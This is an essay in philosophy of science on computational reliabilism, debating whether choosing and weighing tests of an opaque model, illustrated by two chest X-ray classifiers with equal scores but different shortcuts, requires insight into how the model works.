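# Whether judging a model's reliability indicators requires insight into how it works

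## Computational reliabilism and its reliability indicators

Computational reliabilism is a theory in epistemology about computer programs whose workings no person can follow in full, such as large scientific simulations and neural networks. According to the theory, people can be justified in believing the output of such a program if the program is reliable, and they can find out that it is reliable from signs outside its inner workings. These signs, called reliability indicators, include test results, the record of earlier programs of the same kind, and the judgement of experts.

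Juan M. Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, developed computational reliabilism, first for simulations and then for algorithms in general. Critics object that choosing and weighing the reliability indicators already requires understanding how the program works.

### Epistemic opacity

The theory grew out of a problem about simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) observed that computers now carry out parts of science that no scientist can check. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is right. People can differ over which elements are relevant. For example, one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to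 mention.

Ordinary opacity can go away with time or training. Humphreys called epistemic opacity "essential" only when a person, given human nature, could not know all the relevant elements. He argued that most of computational science is essentially opaque because the computations are too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) reconstruct the worry that this threatens belief in the output by treating the relevant elements as steps in a justification, like the lines of a proof. To know such a step, a person must have access to it and be able to check it in a finite time. Someone who understands a processor's logic circuits can write a machine-code program that prints "hello world" and justify everything the machine does in running it, but nobody can do that for a simulation of an epidemic. So if justified belief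 in a result requires surveying the steps that led to it, nobody has a justified belief in the results of most simulations. Computational reliabilists accept that people can't survey these steps, but deny that justification requires it.

The question predates computers. Humphreys noted that philosophers of science have long argued over whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between its input and output to know that the display represents something real.

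### From reliable processes to reliable algorithms

The alternative to surveying the steps comes from process reliabilism, a general theory of justification. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. A reliable process tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, though it need not be perfect. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false ones. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable. A person who has forgotten the evidence for a belief may still be justified in holding it if the evidence was good and memory preserved the belief.

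Goldman also saw that whether a process counts as reliable depends on how one describes it. If the description is so narrow that it covers only one actual case, the process counts as either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Algorithms raise the same problem, since a network might be reliable on chest X-rays from one hospital but unreliable on chest X-rays in general.

Durán and Formanek put a computer simulation in the place of Goldman's mental process. Their definition runs as follows: if a person S believes a proposition p at time t as a result of m, where m is a reliable computer simulation and p is about its results, then S's belief is justified. They borrow an illustration from Goldman. A good cup of coffee from a reliable espresso machine gives reason to expect another good cup, which a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. In terms of probability:

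P(next results trustworthy | a reliable process produced the first) > P(next results trustworthy | an unreliable process produced the first by luck)

This inequality gives no figure for how reliable a program is, and it supports a prediction only when the next case resembles the earlier ones. Durán and Formanek make this restriction explicit when they say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a *similar* one, all else being equal. Much of the later disagreement is about who can tell that two situations are similar, and on what grounds.

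Accounts of justification that leave out the believer's own evidence face a well-known objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts Laurence BonJour's 1980 case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief seems unjustified to BonJour, even though a reliable process produced it. A scientist who accepted a program's output with no evidence about the program would be in much the same position. Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman by requiring researchers to be able to give reasons for any method of checking they rely on, because they want to account for the effort scientists put into testing.

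*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) offers a broader definition. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, scientifically valid or representative of the world most of the time, and for this people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the algorithm in accordance with a range of reliability indicators. The 2018 definition used "if" rather than "if and only if", did not include the indicators, and applied to a single program rather than a system that includes the practices around it.

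Durán treats reliability as a propensity, meaning how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. A track record is only evidence of that propensity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a recent restatement, describes the reasons a track record supplies as defeasible, which means that further information, called a defeater, can overturn them.

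The dispute over insight concerns only how a person can tell that an algorithm is reliable, and for which cases. The algorithm's reliability itself does not depend on whether anyone understands how it works.

### The four original sources

Durán and Formanek named four sources of reliability for simulations. The first is verification and validation. In verification, programmers check that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, which would reveal errors in the code. Validation compares the program's outputs with observations of the real system, for a stated use, and would reveal when the program correctly solves the wrong equations.

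Their second source is robustness analysis. Researchers build several models, or alter the structure of one, and check which results stay the same. A result that appears in all of them is less likely to be an accident of one model's simplifications. Durán and Formanek cite a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into geographical cells linked by travel. The two gave very similar times for the epidemic's peak, but the share of the population infected was 5 to 10 per cent larger in the cell-based model. Ajelli and colleagues traced the gap to that model's assumption that people within a cell mix evenly.

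In the version of robustness analysis that Durán and Formanek adopt, researchers who find that several models share a result then look for the shared structure that generates it. They can often find that structure in simulations built from explicit assumptions, because they know what each model assumes. A trained neural network has no such explicit assumptions to consult, so this indicator cannot be applied to machine learning unchanged.

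The third source is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed. Durán's later example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. The fourth source is expert knowledge. Experts choose a model's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range.

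Durán and Formanek consider some of the four sources stronger than others. They write that expert knowledge alone is a weak source because it can be idiosyncratic, while verification and validation rest on mathematics and are more secure. They make an exception for climate science, where data for validation are scarce and expertise has to play a larger role. They do not quantify how much each source contributes.

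Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the four sources to medical AI. They also suggested a further indicator, transparency, by which they mean procedures that make an algorithm's inner workings interpretable. Surprisingly, they call transparency necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability, although the article's main claim is that computational reliabilism does not require it. By 2026, Durán was presenting transparency as the rival theory.

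### Three types of indicator

The 2026 chapter replaces the four sources with three types. A type is a category of indicator, and a token is a particular instance of it, credited to a particular algorithm. Durán's running example is the system that BenevolentAI, a London drug-discovery company, used to look for a COVID-19 treatment.

The company's scientists began in January 2020, according to *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib*. They used a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about drugs, genes and diseases that software had assembled from databases and published papers. The search led them to baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug already known to reduce inflammation by inhibiting the enzymes JAK1 and JAK2. The graph suggested that the drug might also make it harder for the virus to enter cells, by acting on proteins such as AAK1. The review *Mechanism-aware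 and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* reports that laboratory experiments later confirmed the activity against AAK1. Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021) report in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* that a randomised trial, ACTT-2, then supported the drug's effectiveness and that the US Food and Drug Administration gave it emergency approval.

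Durán's first type of indicator, technical performance, covers accuracy and error rates, as well as how developers collect data, choose an architecture and handle errors. A token of this type in the BenevolentAI case is the use of best-first search, which follows the most promising path through a graph and already had a good record on similar problems.

The second type of indicator, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how well the algorithm incorporates accepted science. Durán imagines a variant, BenevolentAI*, that proposes a drug from data analysis alone, with no biological models or accepted concepts built in. Researchers would have much less reason to believe its proposal until they had fitted it into what they know about the disease and run clinical trials.

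The third type is the social construction of reliability, meaning the debates through which a scientific community accepts, rejects or limits the use of an algorithm's outputs. After the baricitinib proposal appeared, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral response and expose some patients to infections such as shingles. Peter Richardson, who led the BenevolentAI work, and his colleagues largely accepted the concern, and the exchange helped settle which patients the output could be trusted for.

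Durán insists that good performance is never enough by itself to establish reliability. His example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original score was not due merely to memorising. Durán still counts the system as unreliable, because criminality is a social and legal category and nothing in criminology connects it with the shape of a face. This judgement relies on knowledge of the subject and can be made without examining how the network works.

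BenevolentAI is a weaker example than Durán makes it out to be. A knowledge graph is far easier to inspect than a deep neural network, and the company's scientists guided the queries and could see the biological pathways that supported using baricitinib. ACTT-2 tested the drug, so it confirmed only one of the system's outputs, which is weak evidence of how the system would perform on another disease.

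Durán acknowledges that reliability indicators come in degrees, can conflict, and vary in weight with the context and the purposes of the people using the algorithm. A validation technique that suits one algorithm cannot be applied to another without critical discussion. In the chapter, Durán does not settle which indicators are relevant to a given case or how to rank them.

### Testing a model on old cases and new ones

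The most common way to validate a machine learning model is the held-out test. Developers set aside part of their labelled data, train the model on the rest, and compare its answers on the reserved part with the known labels. Durán and Jongsma describe this as the usual procedure for medical systems. A good score shows that the model has learned something that applies beyond its training examples, but it is direct evidence only about cases like the reserved ones.

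Testers can go further by perturbing the model, which means deliberately changing its input or a setting to see whether the output changes as it should. Rotating a photograph of a mole should not change the diagnosis, but altering the mole's border in a way that matters to dermatologists should. Each test therefore relies on a view about which changes should affect the output.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers tested a model and the cases on which people use it. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) give the example of a model that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell. If the virus mutates and those symptoms become less common among the infected, the model's accuracy drops even though the model has not changed. Performance can also drop when a model is used in a new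 place. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians. Ratti and Zuchowski, who defend their own reliabilist theory, therefore distinguish a system's reliability in the setting where developers built it from its reliability in a new one.

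### Three things a judge might know

Someone deciding which tests matter and how far their results extend could draw on three kinds of knowledge. Domain knowledge covers the phenomenon and how people measure it, such as what a dermatologist knows about melanoma and photographs of skin. Knowledge of construction covers the data, training objective and architecture that developers used to make the model. Knowledge of mechanism covers what the trained model computes between input and output, and only this kind is "insight" in the strict sense.

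Someone can know how a model was built without knowing how it works. Durán and Jongsma remark that people who understand the labelling of the data and the mathematics behind an algorithm often still cannot claim insight into its internal working. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports two similar distinctions. Boge separates opacity about *how* a deep network learns from opacity about *what* it learns, and Søgaard separates the question of why training produced certain parameters from the question of why the network gives a certain output for a certain input. A developer may know exactly how a network was built and trained and still be unable to answer either of Søgaard's questions. Humphreys coined the term "representational opacity" for a related difficulty, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects with the fact that nobody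 can tell how such a model represents the phenomenon it is about.

Computational reliabilists accept that a judge needs some knowledge of the model and its domain. Validation takes domain knowledge, and several of Durán's technical indicators, such as data curation and choice of architecture, concern how the model was built. But they deny that the judge must also know the mechanism. The COVID-19 example challenges that denial. Ratti and Zuchowski think that people can anticipate the drop in accuracy only if they know that the model relies on the symptoms that are changing, or can somehow connect what it has learned with what medicine knows about the disease. An epidemiologist could warn that the symptoms are changing, and a developer could say that the training data came from the first year of the pandemic. Would they together know enough to judge whether last year's test results still hold,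 or would someone also have to know what the model computes?

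## The objection that choosing the right tests requires knowing how the model works

In the COVID-19 example, the epidemiologist and the developer have a fairly easy job, because the model takes in a short list of symptoms that anyone can read. A network that classifies X-rays takes in hundreds of thousands of pixels, and nobody chose which ones it would depend on. If testers do not know what a model depends on, how can they tell which tests bear on its reliability?

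The strongest form of the objection has three steps. The wording below is a reconstruction, and the critics discussed later in this section put their points differently.

1. A test supports a model's reliability in use only if the test resembles the use in the respects on which the model's success depends.
2. What the model computes partly fixes those respects.
3. So judging whether a test is relevant requires knowing something of what the model computes.

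Durán and Formanek already accept something close to step 1, since they expect a reliable process to stay reliable only in similar situations. Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others, so "similar" has to mean alike in the ways that matter.

Step 3 requires far less than surveying every computational step, which Humphreys thought impossible. One fact about the model, such as which part of an image its answer depends on, might be enough. The step also applies only to whoever chooses and weighs the tests, so a doctor who relies on that person's judgement doesn't need to know anything about how the model works.

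### Two classifiers with the same score

Imagine that developers at one hospital train two neural networks to detect a lung disease on chest X-rays. The networks share training images, a training objective and an architecture, and differ only in the random numbers from which their training started. The developers test both on 2,000 held-out images from the hospital, half of which show the disease. Each network gets 1,900 right, or 95 per cent.

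Classifier A's answers depend on lung tissue, while classifier B's depend on a small marker that staff at this hospital add to the corner of the image to show the patient's ward. The sickest patients mostly come from one ward, so the marker matches the diagnosis in 95 per cent of the hospital's images. In other hospitals it matches 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The marker is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with the disease.

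The table gives the expected number of correct answers, assuming that A's errors have nothing to do with the marker and that diseased lungs look the same everywhere.

| Images | A correct (lung tissue) | B correct (marker) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from the original hospital | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| of these, 1,900 where the marker matches the diagnosis | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| of these, 100 where it does not | 95 | 0 |
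| 2,000 from other hospitals | 1,900 | 1,000 |

A larger test of the same kind would not tell the classifiers apart. With 2,000 images, chance error is only about one percentage point either way. With 20,000 images from the same hospital, both would still score about 95 per cent.

The test set already contains images that distinguish A from B. On the 100 images where the marker and the diagnosis disagree, A gets about 95 right and B gets none. But a tester would have to think of sorting the images by marker, and could just as well sort them by the patient's age, the make of the scanner or the day of the week.

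Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell the classifiers apart. A radiologist has the domain knowledge to recognize that the disease shows in the lungs and that a ward marker isn't part of it. The radiologist can therefore say that a classifier relying on the marker would be worthless elsewhere, but can't tell from the scores whether either classifier does.

The developer knows how both classifiers were built, including that every training image came from one hospital and that training rewarded any cue that predicted the label. This is a good reason to distrust both classifiers in other hospitals. If the hospital keeps a record of the markers, the developer could also discover the 95 per cent match. The developer would still not know which classifier uses it, because both came from the same data, objective and architecture.

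Someone who knows how B works could tell that its answer depends on a patch in the corner of the image, and could predict that B will fail wherever the patch is no longer associated with the disease. But they could not learn from the network alone that hospital staff put the patch there, or that other hospitals mark their images differently. So even if the objection is right that some insight into how B works is necessary, that insight is not enough to determine where B can be trusted.

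The radiologist and the developer could also work together. If they suspected the marker, they could cover it and run both classifiers again. A's answers would stay the same, but B would make many more mistakes. This counts against the objection, because they would have chosen a relevant test without looking inside either network and before they knew what B computes.

A defender of the objection could answer that the experiment succeeded because it showed what B computes. That answer risks making step 3 trivial, because if every informative experiment counts as learning how the model works, computational reliabilists can agree that such knowledge is needed and keep testing as before. The dispute is only interesting if knowing how the model works means more than knowing which changes in the input alter the output.

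A better answer is that the marker was easy to suspect. Suppose that B depends instead on a faint pattern that one scanner's software leaves across the whole image, and that the hospital uses this scanner mainly for its sickest patients. Radiologists can't see the pattern, so they would not think to cover it up. A trial at a hospital with different scanners would still reveal a drop in B's accuracy, but not the cause, so nobody would know which other hospitals could use B.

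### Validations, perturbations and range of application

The trial at another hospital is a validation, and its value depends on how the second hospital differs from the first. If the second hospital belongs to the same group and marks its images in the same way, B would score 95 per cent again, and the developers would naturally conclude that its accuracy had held up at an independent site. The same trial might be quite informative for A, because the second hospital's patients could be older or have other lung conditions. Whether the trial is demanding therefore depends on which classifier the developers are testing.

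Choosing perturbations raises the same difficulty. A tester might rotate the images slightly, brighten them or blur them a little. Both classifiers would probably pass, since the lungs would still be visible and the marker legible. Ten perturbations of this kind would not reveal B's weakness, while covering one corner of the image would reveal it immediately.

A model's failure on a perturbed input can also be unimportant. A model that reads X-rays might give wrong answers when the image is upside down, but if the hospital's software always turns images the right way up, the failure doesn't affect patients. A radiologist or technician can judge that without knowing anything about the network. So the objection applies only to the part of choosing perturbations that involves finding changes that would expose a weakness nobody suspects.

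The range of application gives the clearest support for step 2. If a new form of the disease changes how the lungs look while staff go on marking images as before, A's accuracy falls and B's stays at 95 per cent. If instead the disease stays the same but the hospital reorganises its wards, B's accuracy falls and A's does not change. Both classifiers had the same score on the same test last year, but each change makes that test out of date for only one of them.

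The size of the mistake is easy to work out. If a share *q* of B's future patients comes from the original hospital and the rest come from elsewhere, B's expected accuracy is

0.95*q* + 0.50(1 − *q*) = 0.50 + 0.45*q*

If half of the patients come from elsewhere, that figure is 72.5 per cent. A judge who knew only the test score would expect 95 per cent whatever the value of *q*.

### How far the conclusion reaches

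People can draw conclusions of different strengths from these cases. On the strong version of the objection, every judgement of reliability requires insight into how the model works. On the moderate version, only judgements about untested conditions require it. On the weak version, insight improves such judgements but isn't required for them.

The strong version is hard to defend. Suppose testers draw cases at random from the population of patients on whom the hospital will use the classifier. Apart from chance error, the sample then resembles those patients in every respect, including ones nobody has thought of. B really is 95 per cent accurate for them, and a judge who says so is right without knowing about the marker. The strong version would also cast doubt on much ordinary knowledge. People judge that their eyesight is good by checking it against things they already know, and very few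 of them could explain how vision works.

The weak version barely challenges computational reliabilists, who can accept that looking inside a model sometimes helps. Durán and Jongsma went further and listed transparency among the reliability indicators.

That leaves the moderate version, which covers more cases than it may seem to. Hospitals use classifiers on future patients, who can't be sampled in advance. Anyone who relies on last month's test assumes that nothing relevant has changed since. When a hospital reorganises its wards, the radiologists may well regard this as an administrative change that doesn't affect the X-ray software.

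But the judge does not always have to know which changes are relevant. If the scanners, staff, patients and procedures have changed little, the judge can reasonably expect the classifier to do as well as before, whatever it depends on. The moderate version is therefore strongest when a model moves to a new hospital or country, where many things change at once and someone has to judge which changes matter.

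### What the critics have written

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), the philosopher Ramón Alvarado raises three challenges to computational reliabilism, both as a general theory of knowledge gained by computer and as a practical answer to the problem of relying on opaque methods. The first concerns the transmission of warrant (whatever gives a person the right to hold a belief) and the properties that are supposed to make a system count as reliable. The second concerns the indispensability of an artefact's endogenous features (those of the artefact itself) to its reliability. The third concerns error-related opacity. Durán refers readers to Alvarado's chapter, and to a paper by Duede (2022), for recent criticism of reliabilism about algorithms.

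John Symons and Alvarado had already argued, in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019), that the warrant for trusting simulations should come from empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. Without these, they think, simulation risks becoming little more than speculation.

They are arguing against the idea that scientists are entitled to trust simulations by default. Alvarado's doctoral dissertation, *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (2020), describes an entitlement as a right to believe something without evidence, so long as there is no reason to doubt it. A driver with a green light may expect cross traffic to stop without knowing anything about the other drivers, but loses that right after seeing one of them swerve. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people have a similar right to accept what others tell them.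 Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms, among others, have extended the idea to simulations, comparing them with expert testimony or the senses.

Alvarado rejects the comparison for several reasons. Scientists do not normally accept each other's results by default, and they use conferences and peer review largely to inspect them. In Burge's account, a process can pass on the warrant for some content if it leaves the content unchanged, as a computer-assisted proof might. But a simulation alters the content, because programmers usually have to replace a physical system's continuous equations with discrete steps that a computer can execute. The evidence for the equations does not automatically become evidence for the output, so scientists must assess the program separately. Alvarado makes the same point about instruments generally. Galileo's contemporaries needed more than a theory of optics to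 accept the telescope, and accurate predictions alone would not have been a satisfactory reason either.

The point about warrants also applies to the two classifiers. Even if the doctors who labelled the training images got every diagnosis right, the evidence behind their diagnoses does not pass to B, because B's answers depend on something else. Trusting B by default would also be dangerous, because it performs well at the original hospital, so nobody has a reason to doubt it.

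This does not yet establish step 3. Symons and Alvarado require empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory, and people can meet all three requirements without knowing how the program works. A computational reliabilist could accept all three, because empirical evidence includes validation and the other two correspond closely to Durán's first two types of indicator. Symons and Alvarado give a strong reason to test a program before trusting it, but they do not show that the tester must know how it works.

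Alvarado's challenge about endogenous features is closer to the numbered argument, but it also leaves a gap, because step 3 claims that the judge has to know something about those features. A system's reliability can require certain internal features even if people can judge that reliability without knowing about them. B's dependence on the marker makes it unreliable elsewhere whether or not anybody knows about the dependence, and a trial elsewhere would show that B is unreliable there.

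If the judge does need to know how the model works, it matters whether people can get that knowledge. Philosophers usually attribute opacity to people's limitations, such as a lack of technical skill, poor practice or the limits of the human mind. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from such limitations. If so, better training would not always give testers the knowledge that step 3 requires.

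In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) discuss the criticism from a position more friendly to computational reliabilism. They cite Alvarado for the view that using indicators outside a system avoids demands for transparency only to some degree. They think anyone who has to justify relying on a system must consider both external indicators and, to some extent, the basic function of its inner workings.

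Their main example is a robot that helps emergency services investigate hazards such as dirty bombs. The screen may show "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator could easily conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limitations would be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt do not expect every operator to acquire a developer's knowledge. They want most users to rely on certification, which would require suitable institutions and industry standards.

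The robot example supports a modest role for knowledge of the system, but the careful operator could have learned the robot's limitations from a manual or from experience. Under certification, the certifier still has to choose the tests, so step 3 applies to the certifier instead of the operator.

### Openings in the theory itself

A strict follower of Goldman could ignore step 3, since Goldman does not require the believer to know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek cannot ignore it, because they apply the JJ-principle, which says that a method must itself be justified, to the methods researchers use to check a simulation.

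The result is a chain of methods used to show that other methods are reliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents start at random positions and move according to their preferences about neighbours. If the program's random number generator is faulty and the starting positions are not random, researchers can't trust the results. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where such a chain ends. The generator in their example is inside the program, but researchers could discover the fault by testing the numbers it produces.

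The objection applies more directly to robustness analysis, because its second step, the search for the structure behind a shared result, requires examining the models themselves. Durán and Formanek take the method from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who calls the shared result the robust property. Researchers use the two steps to form a conditional statement that, other things being equal, a model with this structure will show this property. If they later observe the property in the world, they may infer that a similar structure is probably causing it.

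The inference works only if the models are sufficiently different. Weisberg requires significant changes to a model's structure, and does not count new parameter values or starting conditions. Retraining a network from different random numbers changes only its parameters, so it would not produce a different model in his sense.

Suppose the hospital's developers train ten more networks with different architectures, and all ten score 95 per cent. Their agreement is a robust property. They might agree because they all detect the disease or because they all found the marker, and Weisberg's second step is to examine what generates the agreement. Similarly, Wu and Zhang retrained every layer of their criminality classifier and modified its architecture, and the accuracy stayed the same. Durán does not accept this as a sign that the system is reliable.

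Durán and Formanek have not clearly conceded the objection. Robustness analysis is only one of their four sources, and when a simulation is built from explicit assumptions, knowing how it was built supplies much of what step 3 requires. The software researcher Julian Newman argues that well-designed programs are not opaque, because their modular structure lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one module from those who work on another. No programmer wrote a module for lung tissue or for markers in a trained network, so knowing how the network was built cannot supply as much of what step 3 requires.

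Durán's later chapter also leaves room for the objection, because it does not settle which indicators are relevant to a case or what order and weight to give them. For validation, Durán requires agreement about how well a technique suits the algorithm, the data and the purpose.

The objection concerns the basis of this agreement. Radiologists and engineers who had never thought about the marker could agree in good faith that 2,000 held-out images were a suitable test for B. The test would then be accepted, but they would learn nothing from their agreement about how B performs elsewhere. Durán leaves the question of relevance unanswered, but could answer it without insight into how the model works, by drawing on knowledge of the disease or on the experience a scientific community gains as it uses a model and sees it fail.

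Both responses are compatible with steps 1 and 2 but not with step 3. Those who appeal to accumulated experience deny that anyone has to judge a test's relevance before relying on it, because researchers can adopt tests provisionally and replace the ones that turn out badly. Those who appeal to domain knowledge accept that somebody must judge relevance, but deny that this takes knowledge of the model, since people who understand the disease and the hospital can work out which differences should not affect a diagnosis and then test whether they do. Those who think partial knowledge of the workings is needed accept all three steps, and ask how much "something of what the model computes" has to include.

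## The reply that indicators need not be vetted in advance

According to step 3 of the objection, nobody can judge whether a test is relevant without knowing something about what the model computes. A computational reliabilist might accept that and still ask why anyone has to make the judgement before believing the model's output. Externalism, the view in epistemology that facts of which a believer is unaware can justify a belief, offers one reason to think nobody has to. An externalist may say that it is enough for the model to be reliable. Durán gives a more practical reason, which is that scientists can rely on an indicator now and correct it when an error shows that it is flawed.

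### Being justified and judging that one is

The philosopher William Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, accused several of his contemporaries of confusing two questions. One is whether a person is justified in believing something, such as that a car is parked outside. The other is whether the person is justified in believing *that they are justified*. This higher-level belief can need evidence that the first belief does not. Alston called it a level confusion to assume that both beliefs need the same evidence.

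In Alston's simplest illustration, a diner who can't rule out that dinner is cardboard still gets nourishment if it is ordinary food. His reply to Keith Lehrer is closer to the problem of testing. Lehrer had argued that a person who sees something red cannot justifiably believe that it is red without also knowing that the lighting is normal. Alston replies that the lighting only has to *be* normal. The person needs to know about the lighting to judge their own perception, which is a different task from perceiving.

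The same reply is available for classifiers. Suppose a doctor at another hospital uses classifier A, which depends on lung tissue and is right about 95 per cent of the time there. On the externalist view, the doctor's belief that a patient has the disease is justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the developers chose their tests badly. A second doctor at the same hospital uses classifier B, which depends on the ward marker and does no better than chance there. Both doctors have seen the same test score, and neither knows more than the other, but only the first has a justified belief. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes this element of luck, where two people are alike "from the inside" but only one is justified, as a consequence of reliabilism that some philosophers find disconcerting.

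This reply answers anyone who thinks that people shouldn't believe an opaque algorithm's output until someone has vetted its indicators. But it doesn't help the managers who have to decide whether the hospital should buy A or B. They are asking the higher-level question, and Alston doesn't think that the reliability of a process is enough to answer it, since people often don't know how reliable their sources are. Step 3 is about the people who choose and weigh the tests. They are already making a higher-level judgement, so the charge of level confusion doesn't apply to them.

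An externalist could try the same argument about higher-level beliefs. In Alston's view, such a belief must satisfy some valid principle of justification, but the believer does not have to know the principle or show that it is valid. A tester's belief that a certain test is relevant might then be justified simply because the tester has a reliable way of picking relevant tests. For example, a radiologist who has seen many bad classifiers might habitually test classifiers by covering the corners of images, without being able to explain why.

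The logic of this is sound, but only evidence can show how often people who don't know what a model computes pick the tests that would reveal it. That probably varies: radiologists might do well at testing whether a model relies on ward markers, but badly when it relies on scanner patterns they can't see.

### Where the chain of reasons ends

Durán and Formanek agree only partly with the externalist. Under the JJ-principle, they ask a researcher to give reasons for every method of checking a simulation, but not to justify the simulation's steps.

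Durán and Formanek describe the result as a "retrospective reliability chain". Verification and validation depend on mathematics and the empirical sciences. The record of past implementations depends on theories about how scientific communities work. When these sources change, researchers have to approve them again. Opacity can also return further along the chain, because the program that checks a simulation may be as hard to follow as the simulation itself. They leave open where the chain ends.

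Other sciences may be no better off, since no method could meet a demand for reasons behind every reason. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that people need an accepted criterion to settle a dispute about the criterion of truth, and can't have one until they have settled the dispute. Alston answers a modern version of this argument by saying that the regress "never gets started", since a valid principle only has to exist. Durán and Formanek can't give that answer about their indicators, because they have asked for reasons, but they can say that mathematicians face the same difficulty. Mathematicians can't check a claim about all natural numbers one number at a time, so they use methods such as induction, and in the early twentieth century they argued at length about what justified such methods.

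Statistics is a closer comparison. Lin (2024) argues in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning* that classical statistics, model selection and machine learning share a foundation that is reliabilist but also fits internalism, the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. With confidence intervals, for example, a statistician can prove that a method of calculating a range from a random sample will capture the true value 95 per cent of the time, which gives the user a reason to consider the method reliable. The chain of reasons still ends with the assumption that the sample is random, but people can find out how the researchers picked it. The hospital's test of its two classifiers has this kind of support for patients like those in the sample, but not for patients elsewhere.

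In the 2026 chapter, Durán compares reliability indicators with the grounds for trusting a microscope. These include the optical laws behind its design and calibration, the observer's prior knowledge, and a community with the expertise to judge what observers report. The comparison supports him on the length of the regress, because nobody has found a final justification for trusting microscopes either. But the inference from tested to untested cases is weaker for opaque models. Optical theory gives a biologist a reason to expect that a lens calibrated on a ruled glass slide will magnify a cell by the same amount, whereas a radiologist has no comparable theory about how a network tested at one hospital will perform on another hospital's images.

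Testers can also make a chain look stronger than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Jonathan Vogel's case of Roxanne, a driver who believes her fuel gauge without any reason to think it reliable. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. One diagnosis of her mistake is that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge. The trial of classifier B at a hospital that marks its images in the same way has a similar defect, because no result could have shown that B depends on the marker.

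Durán and Formanek therefore need to explain why researchers may reasonably stop asking for reasons. *Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* challenges a position close to theirs, that of rationalists who think every belief needs justifying. It argues that if these rationalists use Alston's distinction to escape the sceptic, they become fideists, people whose basic commitments rest on faith. Durán's later work suggests a more modest answer, that researchers stop asking where they have no particular reason for doubt and start again when an error gives them one.

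### Errors too rare to change the score

That answer works best when errors are common enough to lower an algorithm's score. Humphreys raised a harder case in a 2020 lecture. Durán (2025) reconstructs it and tries to answer it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Humphreys had long held that computational science must do without transparency, and he defined a reliable process as one that produces a high proportion of accurate representations. In the lecture he argued that some outputs are radically wrong but too few to change that proportion. He called them statistically insignificant but serious errors, and thought that even one could be reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable.

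Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, retell his thought experiment about a man called Roger, who labels photographs of cubes and is nearly always right. Occasionally, he calls a cube a hippopotamus. People who saw this would doubt that Roger's beliefs about cubes were well justified, even though his success rate had barely changed.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply the point to medicine. In their example, an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI system that is right in 990 disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. They think it would be too hasty to side with the AI on frequency alone, because people have a fair idea of what an oncologist's 50 mistakes are like and may have no idea what the AI's 10 are like.

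Their own term, "strange error", covers mistakes that would strike people as radically wrong and that result from a change in the input that people can't see or would consider irrelevant. In the most famous example, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues altered a photograph of a panda in a way that people could hardly notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Strange errors also happen without tampering. Researchers assembled ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that cause radical errors in a standard image network. In medicine, the risk grows with the number of possible answers. A system that only reports whether a disease is present has little room for a radical error, but one that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions could report meningitis when the patient has a brain tumour.

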